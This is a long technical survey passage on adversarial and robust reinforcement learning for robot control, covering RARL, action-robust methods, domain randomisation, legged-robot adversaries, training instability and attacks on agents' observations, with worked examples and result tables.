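Pinto and colleagues trained both the agent and the adversary with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise overfit to one fixed pattern of forces.

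Pinto and colleagues wanted the policy to do well in the worst fraction of cases, as measured by conditional value at risk. Random sampling rarely produces those cases, whereas the adversary is trained to produce them. Raising the limit on the adversary's force makes training more pessimistic, much like focusing on a smaller and worse fraction of cases, but very large forces make learning unstable.

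For each of five simulated tasks, the researchers trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, all from different random starting points. The table gives the clean return of the best policy from each method, with its standard deviation.

| Task | Where the adversary's forces act | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
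| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The best RARL policy's return was 7% higher than the best baseline policy's on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL's average return over the 50 policies was higher than the baseline's on all four tasks. Robustness therefore came with little or no loss of return without disturbances on these tasks, unlike in the pendulum experiment by Morimoto and Doya.

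To test robustness, the researchers first trained a new adversary against each finished policy, which is an adaptive attack. They also changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, separately and together. RARL policies kept more of their return in all these tests, including for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. This supports the paper's central hypothesis, since the RARL agents had trained only against forces and never with a different mass or friction.

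Some of the learned attacks were subtle. When the pendulum was upright and its cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pendulum from falling, and risked running out of bounds. A push in the opposite direction would have been less effective because the agent could have slowed down.

However, the baseline policies trained without any disturbances, so the results do not show whether random pushes would have helped the agents as much as the learned adversary did.

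### Corrupting the agent's actions

RARL needs a simulator that lets a second player push on the robot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary access only to the agent's own commands. A single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets its strength, and it can interfere in one of two ways:

- **Replacement.** With probability $\alpha$, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the agent's action $a$. This resembles an abrupt event such as a sudden push.
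- **Blending.** At every step, the robot executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. This resembles a constant opposing force, such as the extra resistance of a robot that is heavier than its model.

Tessler and colleagues proved that the replacement version always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, while the blending version may not. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the reward is the distance of the executed action from zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Under blending, an agent that always chooses 1 gets no reward, because the adversary chooses −1 and cancels it out. An agent that chooses between 1 and −1 by tossing a coin averages 0.5 whatever the adversary does. Under replacement, an agent that always chooses 1 averages at least 0.5, because its action is executed unchanged half the time.

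They also proved that the replacement version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, so the robust Bellman equation applies to it. The engineer only has to choose $\alpha$, which is much easier than specifying a set of transition probabilities. However, the resulting set contains only changes that a different action could have produced. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gave an algorithm for the replacement version whose data requirements grow at the best possible rate.

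Tessler and colleagues modified DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques. They tuned the settings on Hopper, chose $\alpha=0.1$, and used the same settings on other simulated robots. In most tasks, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG when the robot's mass changed, when random actions replaced some of its own, and when nothing disturbed it. The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the replacement version did worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for a task that leaves little room for error.

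In a further test, the adversary affected the learning updates but never the actions that the robot executed during training. The blending version kept most of its improvement, so most of its benefit did not depend on practising under attack. The replacement version lost its advantage, so its agent had to experience the bad actions as well as learn from the modified updates.

### Random environments or the worst one?

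The main alternative to an adversary is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new physical properties at random, usually for each episode. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass, friction, motor strength, sensor noise, delays and external pushes among the common choices. As *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, points out, this method maximises the average return over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$,

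$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\mid\pi,p\right],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means that every environment in the set is equally likely. Suppose a robot may have to walk on any of ten floors. One policy earns 100 on nine of them and falls on the tenth, earning 0. Another earns 80 on every floor. Domain randomisation prefers the first policy, whose average is 90, while worst-case training prefers the second.

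Domain randomisation is simpler to run because it doesn't require training a second policy. It has also worked on difficult physical tasks. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers widened the ranges of randomisation as their policy improved, and in 2019 used the resulting policy to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. The same review concludes that the caution produced by worst-case training is justified when the robot's future conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

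Randomisation, too, can make a policy overly cautious if the ranges are too wide. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomisation to training with four increasingly wide ranges. A narrow range often improved performance under changed dynamics, but widening it further could undo the gain. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) found that policies trained with the same randomisation had very different worst-case scores depending on the random seed.

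The broadest direct comparison favours randomisation, at least for changes in dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions, such as different gravity, body shape or motor strength. With returns rescaled so that 0 and 100 were the reference levels for poor and good performance, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. In a separate set of tests on Hopper, domain randomisation combined with the SAC algorithm performed best under changed dynamics and delays, ahead of RARL. A method that trains against corrupted observations did best when the disturbance affected the agent's actions, so the type of disturbance a method is designed for is a poor predictor of where it will help.

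This does not establish that random environments are better than a learned adversary. The RARL agents used PPO or TRPO instead of SAC, and Chen and colleagues note that the results partly reflect the strength of the underlying algorithm. Their dynamics tests also used preset or random changes, similar to those used in training with domain randomisation. They did not train a new disturbance agent against the finished policy in any of those tests.

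RARL can also fail. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), RARL variants did poorly on both safety and efficiency in simulated driving, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover.

### Finding hidden weaknesses in four-legged robots

Experiments on legged robots compare learned and random disturbances more directly. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first tests a simple controller in simulation on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. Four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons in each direction, never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time.

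People were not much better than the random tests at toppling the simulated robot. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to try it with a joystick. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned adversary that could act only five times a second needed 1.4 seconds.

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition for robots in underground environments. Their adversary could change the speed and turning commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its tilt by up to 3°, and, in simulation, apply up to 15 N to its feet. It had to make these changes gradually. These limits are realistic, since the robot's tilt estimate was sometimes off by almost 3° on flat indoor ground. Within these limits, no single type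 of attack succeeded, but any combination of two did.

With false commands and tilt errors of up to 3°, the attack made the robot lose its balance both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers limited the tilt error to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both.

A zero-sum reward like RARL's did not work here, because an adversary that received the negative of the robot's walking reward made the robot walk badly, with poor speed control and strained joints, but didn't make it fall. Shi and colleagues instead penalised the adversary for every moment the robot stayed up, and gave it smaller rewards for tilting the robot's body, shaking it or overloading the joints.

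To repair the controller, they continued its training in simulation, using the learned adversary in 5% of cases and ordinary random disturbances in the rest. A higher share could have made the robot overcautious. They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller, and these failed even with tilt errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot. The repaired robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on every terrain tested, so the repair barely affected normal walking.

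Retraining against an adversary can leave a controller vulnerable to disturbances that the adversary did not apply. In another experiment, the researchers let an adversary push the simple controller to one side only, then retrained the controller against those pushes. A new adversary that could push to both sides made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing from the side that the first had not used. The failed attacks on the stronger controller are therefore good evidence that it is robust to tilt errors, false commands and small forces on the feet, but not that it is robust to disturbances its adversary could not apply.

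A controller trained with random forces of up to 100 N withstood stronger learned attacks than one trained without random forces, but it still fell. Training it further against the learned adversary made it even more robust, so the two methods can complement each other.

### Making the adversary pay for force

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, returned to the H-infinity idea that a disturbance should have a price. Their disturbance agent pushes the trunk of a simulated four-legged robot with up to 100 N. It tries to maximise

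$$C-\eta\|d\|,$$

where $\|d\|$ is the size of the force and $C$ is the cost, meaning the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot actually earns. The robot's policy maximises its own reward under a constraint that keeps the cost below $\eta$ times the force. The constraint loosens when the robot is moving towards a better state, so that it has time to recover from a push. During training, $\eta$ gradually follows the measured ratio of cost to force, which tightens the requirement as the robot improves.

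The experiment separated the effects of the learned disturbance agent and the constraint by training four policies, one with both, one with neither and one with each alone. The two policies without the learned agent trained with random forces whose maximum rose slowly from 0 to 100 N. Applying random forces of up to 100 N from the start made training collapse.

Under random forces of up to 100 N, the full method followed speed commands about as well as the baseline on slopes, and better on stairs and uneven ground. It also recovered better from sudden pushes of 150 N. The difference was much greater when Long and colleagues trained a new disturbance agent against each finished policy. The three other policies failed at the first attack, while the full method withstood many. Training with a learned adversary therefore seems to help most against targeted disturbances, which random tests can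 easily miss.

The policy trained with the learned disturbance agent but without the constraint failed almost immediately on every terrain, even under random forces. Long and colleagues prove that the constraint bounds the loss of performance for a given amount of force, but the proof requires a condition to hold in every state the robot visits, which training enforces only on average. *Taming the Adversary* proposes a related method that uses the ratio of cost to disturbance as the objective itself, and it also lacks a formal H-infinity guarantee.

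On physical robots, the full method let a Unitree Aliengo cross stairs and slippery surfaces while people pulled and kicked it. A smaller Unitree A1 stood on its hind legs and stayed up when heavy objects hit it. These demonstrations did not compare the method with another controller. In simulation, the policy for standing on two legs fell less often than one trained with random forces when pushed with 100 to 150 N, although neither had trained with more than 50 N.

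### Humanoid robots

More recent work applies learned adversaries to humanoids, which are harder to balance. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains policies for the Unitree G1 against an adversary that searches for their weaknesses. This training increased the success rate on difficult terrain by 40% and reduced the error in following whole-body movements by 32%. *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* uses the robot's own body as the source of disturbance. One policy controls the legs and another the upper body, and each learns to do its task despite the other's movements.

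Another option is to give the policy a running estimate of the external disturbance, as *ADAPT* (2026) did for a humanoid. The humanoid walked better under pushes than it did with a policy that had the same network and training but no estimate, including when the forces were stronger than any in training. *ADAPT* also tested the policy on a real robot by pushing its torso and shoulder and by hanging weights of 1 to 4 kg from one hand. The comparison of the two policies measures the effect of the estimate, but it doesn't show whether providing one works better than training against an adversary.

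## Why is training against a disturbance agent unstable, and what helps?

The disturbance agent and the robot's policy learn at the same time, so each faces a problem that keeps changing. Training can fail in three ways. The two may cycle around a solution without converging. The disturbance agent may become so strong that the robot fails whatever it does, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Or the policy may learn to counter only the disturbance agent it trains against and remain vulnerable to others.

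### Circling

The simplest example of circling is a game in which the agent chooses a number $x$, the adversary chooses a number $y$, and the agent's payoff is $xy$. For instance, $x$ could be how far a robot walking east leans to the north, and $y$ the strength of a crosswind from the north. The payoff is positive when the robot leans into the wind and negative when it leans the other way. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$.

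If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

$$x'=x+0.1y,\qquad y'=y-0.1x .$$

From $x=1$, $y=0$, the adversary starts a wind from the south and the robot gradually leans less to the north. By the time the robot leans south, the wind is strong, and the adversary begins to turn it around. A full circle takes about 63 steps. Squaring and adding the two equations gives

$$x'^2+y'^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2),$$

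so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$. After 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times as large. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but never reverse it.

Taking turns helps only partly. If the players alternate single steps, they stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never stop circling it. If each takes more than 20 steps before the other moves, the swings grow without limit.

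Gradient training can also stop in the wrong place. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies the payoff $x^2y^2-xy$, whose equilibrium is again at zero. It proves that if $xy$ starts above 0.5, training with very small steps ends at a point where $xy=0.5$. The slope there is zero, so a gradient method doesn't move, even though the agent's payoff is −0.25 and it could get 0 by choosing $x=0$.

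### When alternating training destabilises a controller

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, analysed alternating training in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and costs are quadratic. In their one-dimensional example, the state $s$ (say, a pole's tilt) changes according to

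$$s'=2.7s-0.45u-0.15w,\qquad u=-Ks,\quad w=-Ls,$$

where $u$ is the agent's action and $w$ the disturbance. The agent learns the number $K$ and the adversary learns $L$. The agent minimises, and the adversary maximises, the sum of $s^2+u^2-2.0736w^2$ over time, so the adversary pays for the force it uses. Each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$, and the system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$, it is about 0.36.

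Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. The multiplier is 0.63, so the state shrinks toward zero. But when the adversary trains against this fixed controller, $L$ rises past 2.47, the multiplier exceeds 1, and the state grows without limit.

Starting from $K=-6.6$ avoids this problem, and the adversary settles at $L\approx-2.56$ within 100 updates. But when the agent then trains against this fixed adversary, the agent destabilises the system. This happens because the penalty on the adversary's force at this $L$ is about $13.6s^2$, far more than the direct cost $s^2$ of the error. The agent can therefore lower the total cost by weakening its control and letting the state grow, which increases the adversary's penalty.

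A safe starting policy must satisfy the H-infinity limit on the error that a disturbance can cause. In this example, the condition is

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1.44\,\left(1-|2.7+0.45K|\right)}<1 .$$

The left side is about 1.33 at $K=-4.6$ and 0.95 at $K=-6.6$. Training also failed from $K=-6.6$, so the update schedule matters too. Zhang and colleagues proved that a double loop works, in which the adversary is trained to its best response before each small step by the agent. If the first policy satisfies the condition, so does every later one, and the agent converges to the equilibrium with an error of order $1/N$ after $N$ steps.

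They also showed how to repair a bad starting policy. The algorithm changes $K$ slightly in both directions, measures how the left side of the condition responds, and moves $K$ in the direction that lowers it, repeating until the left side is below 1. After this repair, even simple alternating steps converged from $K=-4.6$. The proofs cover only linear systems, but they suggest that a policy should already withstand some disturbance before adversarial training begins.

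### Sampling policies with Langevin dynamics

Kamalaruban and colleagues tried to avoid bad stopping points by looking for mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over policies. Their algorithm samples from these distributions using Langevin dynamics, a method that adds random noise to each gradient step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\xi ,$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's weights, $J$ its return, $\eta$ the step size, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\xi$ a random draw from a normal distribution. The adversary does the same with the sign of the gradient reversed. Each player repeats the step up to 15 times against a fixed opponent, then moves its weights most of the way to a running average of the results. In the game with payoff $x^2y^2-xy$, the noise pushes the players off the points where gradient methods get stuck.

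The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, using the blended-action adversary of Tessler and colleagues at a strength of 0.1. When they changed the robots' mass or friction, policies trained with Langevin dynamics generally did better than those trained with two gradient methods. The Langevin policies also succeeded on InvertedPendulum, where the earlier action-robust method had done poorly. However, the researchers gave their own method an advantage by trying 24 combinations of noise settings per task for it and only six for each of the others.

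The noise in Langevin training may also help for reasons unrelated to the game between agent and adversary. Without an adversary, Langevin training produced policies about as robust as those from ordinary gradient training with one, or more robust.

### A population of adversaries

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) addresses overfitting to a single adversary. If a robot's only adversary is a wind that always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. Adding random variation to the wind's force doesn't solve this, because the variations cancel out over time and the robot can still counter the average force. It never learns that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

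One method trains several adversaries with different random starting weights and draws one at random for each episode. Each adversary learns only from the episodes it plays in. If the agent becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness.

To test for overfitting, the researchers paired agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained against three were generally robust to all of them. The researchers also tested the agents in eight new conditions, in which some parts of the robot's body had high friction and others low. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

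| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

Training against a population of adversaries rather than a single one helped greatly on Hopper, modestly on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant but badly on HalfCheetah, where the agent specialised in low friction and did poorly in all other conditions. With a different range of friction, domain randomisation was the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

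On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries. Robustness rose as they added adversaries, up to three, and then roughly declined. This may be because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it. They had no firm theory of why populations help, but suggested that a single adversary might work as well as a population if it had a source of randomness that let it pick a wind direction and keep to it.

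### Letting the agent move first

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) changes both the order of play and the adversary's reward. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. This fits robust training because engineers choose a policy before it faces real-world conditions.

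The agent acts as the leader, and its gradient includes the adversary's expected response. In the crosswind game, suppose the adversary always responds to $x$ with $y=-x$. An agent that anticipates this maximises $-x^2$ and moves $x$ straight to zero instead of circling.

The new reward stops the adversary from making the task impossible. It maximises

$$\alpha\,(-R)+(1-\alpha)\,V^{*},$$

where $R$ is the agent's return and $V^*$ is the highest return that any agent could earn under the same disturbance. A second agent, trained specially for that disturbance, provides an estimate of $V^*$. Suppose the adversary can block a road completely, so that every driver earns 0, or create a tight gap in traffic, where the agent earns 20 and the specially trained driver 100. With $\alpha=1$, the original zero-sum reward, the adversary blocks the road. With $\alpha=0.5$, the gap gives the adversary a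 reward of 40 and the blocked road gives it nothing, so it chooses the gap.

Something similar happened in a simulated motorway task, where the agent had to merge while the adversary controlled another car. After about 20 training iterations, the zero-sum adversary had learned to keep the lane blocked, and the agent drove into the end of the ramp. With $\alpha=0.5$ and Stackelberg updates, the agent learned to merge and then move immediately to the far lane. It also performed much better at other levels of aggressiveness in the other car.

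In a lunar-landing task, the adversary delayed the agent's commands by up to ten steps. Agents trained with $\alpha=0.4$ or $0.5$ were robust, while those trained with $0.6$ or $1$ were too cautious and those trained with $0$ were not robust. With the reward fixed at $\alpha=0.5$, Stackelberg updates were steadier than alternating ones, so the order of play helped independently of the reward.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) also found adversarial training unstable and adopted a Stackelberg formulation. The resulting policies did better under light perturbations than policies from normal adversarial training.

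### Strengthening the adversary gradually

A curriculum starts with an easy adversary and makes it harder as the agent improves. The obvious way is to raise the limit on its force. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, instead kept the force limit fixed and varied how well the adversary chose its actions. In their method, QARL, the adversary picks action $a$ with probability proportional to

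$$e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect after that action. At a very high temperature $\lambda$, the adversary acts at random. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it always chooses the most harmful action. If one push would cost the agent 10 points more than another, the adversary picks it about 73% of the time at $\lambda=10$ and almost always at $\lambda=1$.

QARL draws $\lambda$ from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards zero. Each shift must be small and must keep the agent's expected return above a set threshold. If the agent starts to fail, the adversary stops improving or becomes more random again.

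Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated tasks. They trained a new adversary against each finished policy, and separately changed physical properties such as mass and friction with no adversary present. The table shows the average change relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

| Method | Against a new adversary | Under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
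| Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Only QARL did better than ordinary training when tested against a new adversary. The researchers had deliberately made the adversary's forces strong, which hindered learning in the other methods. In a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, for example, the adversary could easily keep RARL and Langevin agents from succeeding. The comparison suggests that limiting an adversary's skill works better than limiting its force, since the two approaches used similar automatic schedules but had very different results.

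In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze with a strong side wind. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg while walking with the others, and could withstand four times the force it had faced in training. The RARL agent never learned to reach the goal.

### Reward-preserving attacks

A curriculum adjusts the adversary over the course of training, whereas the reward-preserving attacks that Schott and colleagues proposed in January 2026 vary in strength from state to state. An attack $\xi$ is allowed after action $a$ in state $s$ only if

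$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right],$$

where each $Q$ is the return of a policy that has fully adapted to the attack in question: $\xi$, the worst possible attack, or none.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how readily the agent gives up return for safety. Suppose a risky route is worth 100 without attacks and 20 in the worst case, while a safe route is worth 80 and 40. If the adversary uses its full allowance, the risky route is worth $20+80\alpha$ and the safe route $40+40\alpha$, so the agent takes the safe one when $\alpha$ is below 0.5. But if the worst attack wipes out all reward everywhere, both worst cases are equal and the agent always prefers the risky route. It can still learn to recover from attacks, but not to avoid dangerous places. The overall limit on attacks therefore must not be too loose.

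Nobody can compute these $Q$-values exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm estimates them. It takes the direction of the attack from an existing gradient method and chooses only the size:

1. Keep a slowly updated copy of the agent as a stand-in for the fully adapted policy.
2. Train extra networks to predict that copy's return under attacks of different sizes.
3. In each state, test 40 candidate sizes and find the largest that keeps the predicted return above the threshold.
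4. Draw the actual size at random, so that it exceeds this value only 1% of the time.
5. Update the agent, the prediction networks and the copy, and repeat.

The random draw makes most attacks much weaker than the threshold allows, and the occasional stronger ones give the prediction networks a wider range of examples.

The researchers tested the algorithm on HalfCheetah with attacks on the agent's observations. They trained an agent normally for 20 million steps, then adversarially for 30 million more. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but less than $\alpha=0.6$ did. With two other types of attack, some specialised agents did slightly better at particular sizes, but worse without attacks or under stronger ones.

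This evidence is promising but comes from a single task, with three training runs per setting. The theory also covers changes to the dynamics, and in a small grid world with such changes, the method reached a goal that ordinary robust planning was too cautious to approach. The paper leaves deep-learning experiments with such changes for future work. The learned copy only approximates a fully adapted policy, so the algorithm can't guarantee that the agent keeps the intended share of its reward.

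### Computing costs and reproduction

Training against a population of adversaries is the least expensive remedy. Vinitsky and colleagues processed all the adversaries in one batch, so running several took no longer than running one, although memory limited the number to eleven. They published their code and trained policies, and estimated that repeating the whole study would cost about $100.

Langevin training takes up to 15 inner steps per update, but a version with one step and no adversary needs no more computation than ordinary training. QARL needs extra episodes to estimate the agent's return at different temperatures. Reward-preserving training needs additional prediction networks, and its code was not yet available when the method was published.

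The Stackelberg method is the hardest to scale. Its updates use second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights, so a policy with 10,000 weights has about 100 million of them. The method must also keep training the second agent that estimates $V^*$. Huang and colleagues pointed to faster approximations but did not use them.

Attempts to reproduce the earlier methods had mixed results. Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against a single adversary slightly lowered Hopper's average return across a range of masses and frictions, from 1182 to 1094, whereas Pinto and colleagues had reported clear gains. But Vinitsky's adversary altered the agent's actions, while Pinto's applied forces to a carefully chosen part of the body. In tests by Reddi and colleagues, RARL and Langevin training improved robustness to changed conditions, but agents trained with either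 method did worse against a new adversary than agents trained normally. Reddi and colleagues did not test populations or the Stackelberg method. The evidence for these two, for QARL and for reward-preserving attacks comes from their developers' own experiments.

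## How can an agent be trained to tolerate small errors in what it observes?

An agent can fail in a situation it has mastered if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. For example, a car that plans its route from a GPS position may hit a wall because the position is a little off. The obvious remedy, borrowed from image classification, is to attack the agent's observations during training so that it learns to tolerate such errors.

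### Mixing attacked observations into training

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until they played well. They then used FGSM to perturb a random share of the observations, at a budget of 0.004, or about one grey level in an 8-bit image. When 20% or 40% of observations were perturbed, the agents' returns fell and then recovered. The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on clean frames, and better when FGSM perturbed every frame. When 80% or 100% of observations were perturbed during training, the agents never recovered.

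These tests used the same one-step attack as the training. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated this kind of training with half of the frames under attack, then tested the agents with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps instead of one large one. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the trained agent scored 10.1 on clean frames and −21 under a ten-step attack. An ordinary DQN scored 21 and −21, so the training roughly halved the score on clean frames without improving the score under attack.

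Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that uses the agent's own Q-values to search for a nearby observation that makes the agent take the worst action for its true state. They aimed to make agents cope better with changes in physical properties such as mass and friction, and training under the attack did so, but their evaluation did not focus on perturbed observations. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents with a version of this attack on half of the steps, the return without an attack on the Hopper robot fell from 3,168 to 174. It fell to 6 when they trained with the attack on every step.

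One likely reason is that the attacks kept the agents from getting much reward to learn from. The attack also suited PPO poorly, because PPO learns the value of each state but not of each action. The attacker therefore had to look for the observation with the lowest value, and an observation that looks like a bad state doesn't necessarily make the agent choose a bad action.

### The state-adversarial MDP

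Zhang and colleagues then formalize the problem as a state-adversarial MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with an adversary $\nu$ between the environment and the agent. When the true state is $s$, the agent observes $\nu(s)$ and chooses its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The reward and the next state still depend on $s$. The adversary must pick $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations, usually all those within $\varepsilon$ of $s$.

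This setting differs from a partially observable MDP, in which observation errors follow fixed probabilities and don't adapt to the agent's weaknesses. It also differs from a robust MDP, in which nature changes the true next state. The theory assumes that the adversary follows a rule that depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. Most early attacks on Atari agents satisfy this assumption.

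Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the observations it can show, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. If it shows $\hat s$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a),$$

because the agent's fixed reaction to $\hat s$ is now just part of the environment. The standard results for MDPs therefore apply. A best attack exists, it needs no randomness, and the agent's value under it satisfies

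$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,\tilde Q(s,a),$$

where $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected $\tilde V$ of the next state. The right-hand side is a contraction, so repeated sweeps converge to the answer, as in robust value iteration. For large problems the attacker can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the approach of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021).

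### Why no policy need be best in every state

Finding the best policy for the agent is harder. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms and presses one button. In room A, the red button earns 1 and the blue button earns 0. In room B, the rewards are reversed. The attacker can make either room look like the other. The table shows what four policies earn under the worst attack.

| Policy | Return in room A | Return in room B |
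|---|---|---|
| Press the button that suits the observed room | 0 | 0 |
| Always press red | 1 | 0 |
| Always press blue | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy earns 1 in both rooms without an attacker, but 0 in both when there is one. No policy can earn 1 in both rooms under attack. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot presses red when it observes room A, and $q$ the probability when it observes room B. In room A the attacker shows whichever room makes red less likely, so the robot earns $\min(p,q)$. In room B it earns $1-\max(p,q)$. The two returns add up to $1-|p-q|$, which is never more than 1.

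An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best in every state, and that policy doesn't need to randomise. Neither property is guaranteed here. A policy that was best in every state would have to earn 1 in both rooms, which no policy can do, and no deterministic policy does as well in both rooms as flipping a coin.

Zhang and colleagues proved the general result with a three-state example in which the agent can earn up to 100 over a long episode. The best ordinary policy earns 100 from every state without an attacker and 0 with one. Choosing actions at random earns 50 on average from every state, while always taking the first action earns 0 from one state and 100 from the other two.

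A designer can still rank policies by their average return over the starting states. If 70% of episodes start in room A, always pressing red is best, with an average return of 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also suggest studying policies that remember earlier observations and might use them to infer the true state.

### How much an attack can cost

Both constant policies and the coin have the same defence: they react identically to every observation, so the attacker has no influence. This suggests limiting how much the agent's behaviour can change within $B(s)$. Zhang and colleagues proved that

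$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value without an attack, $\tilde V$ the value under the worst attack, and $D_{TV}$ the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities. The constant is

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R| .$$

The proof uses a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that compares the returns of two policies. The proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term of that theorem. With the factor restored, the constant becomes $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 1% larger than without it when $\gamma=0.99$.

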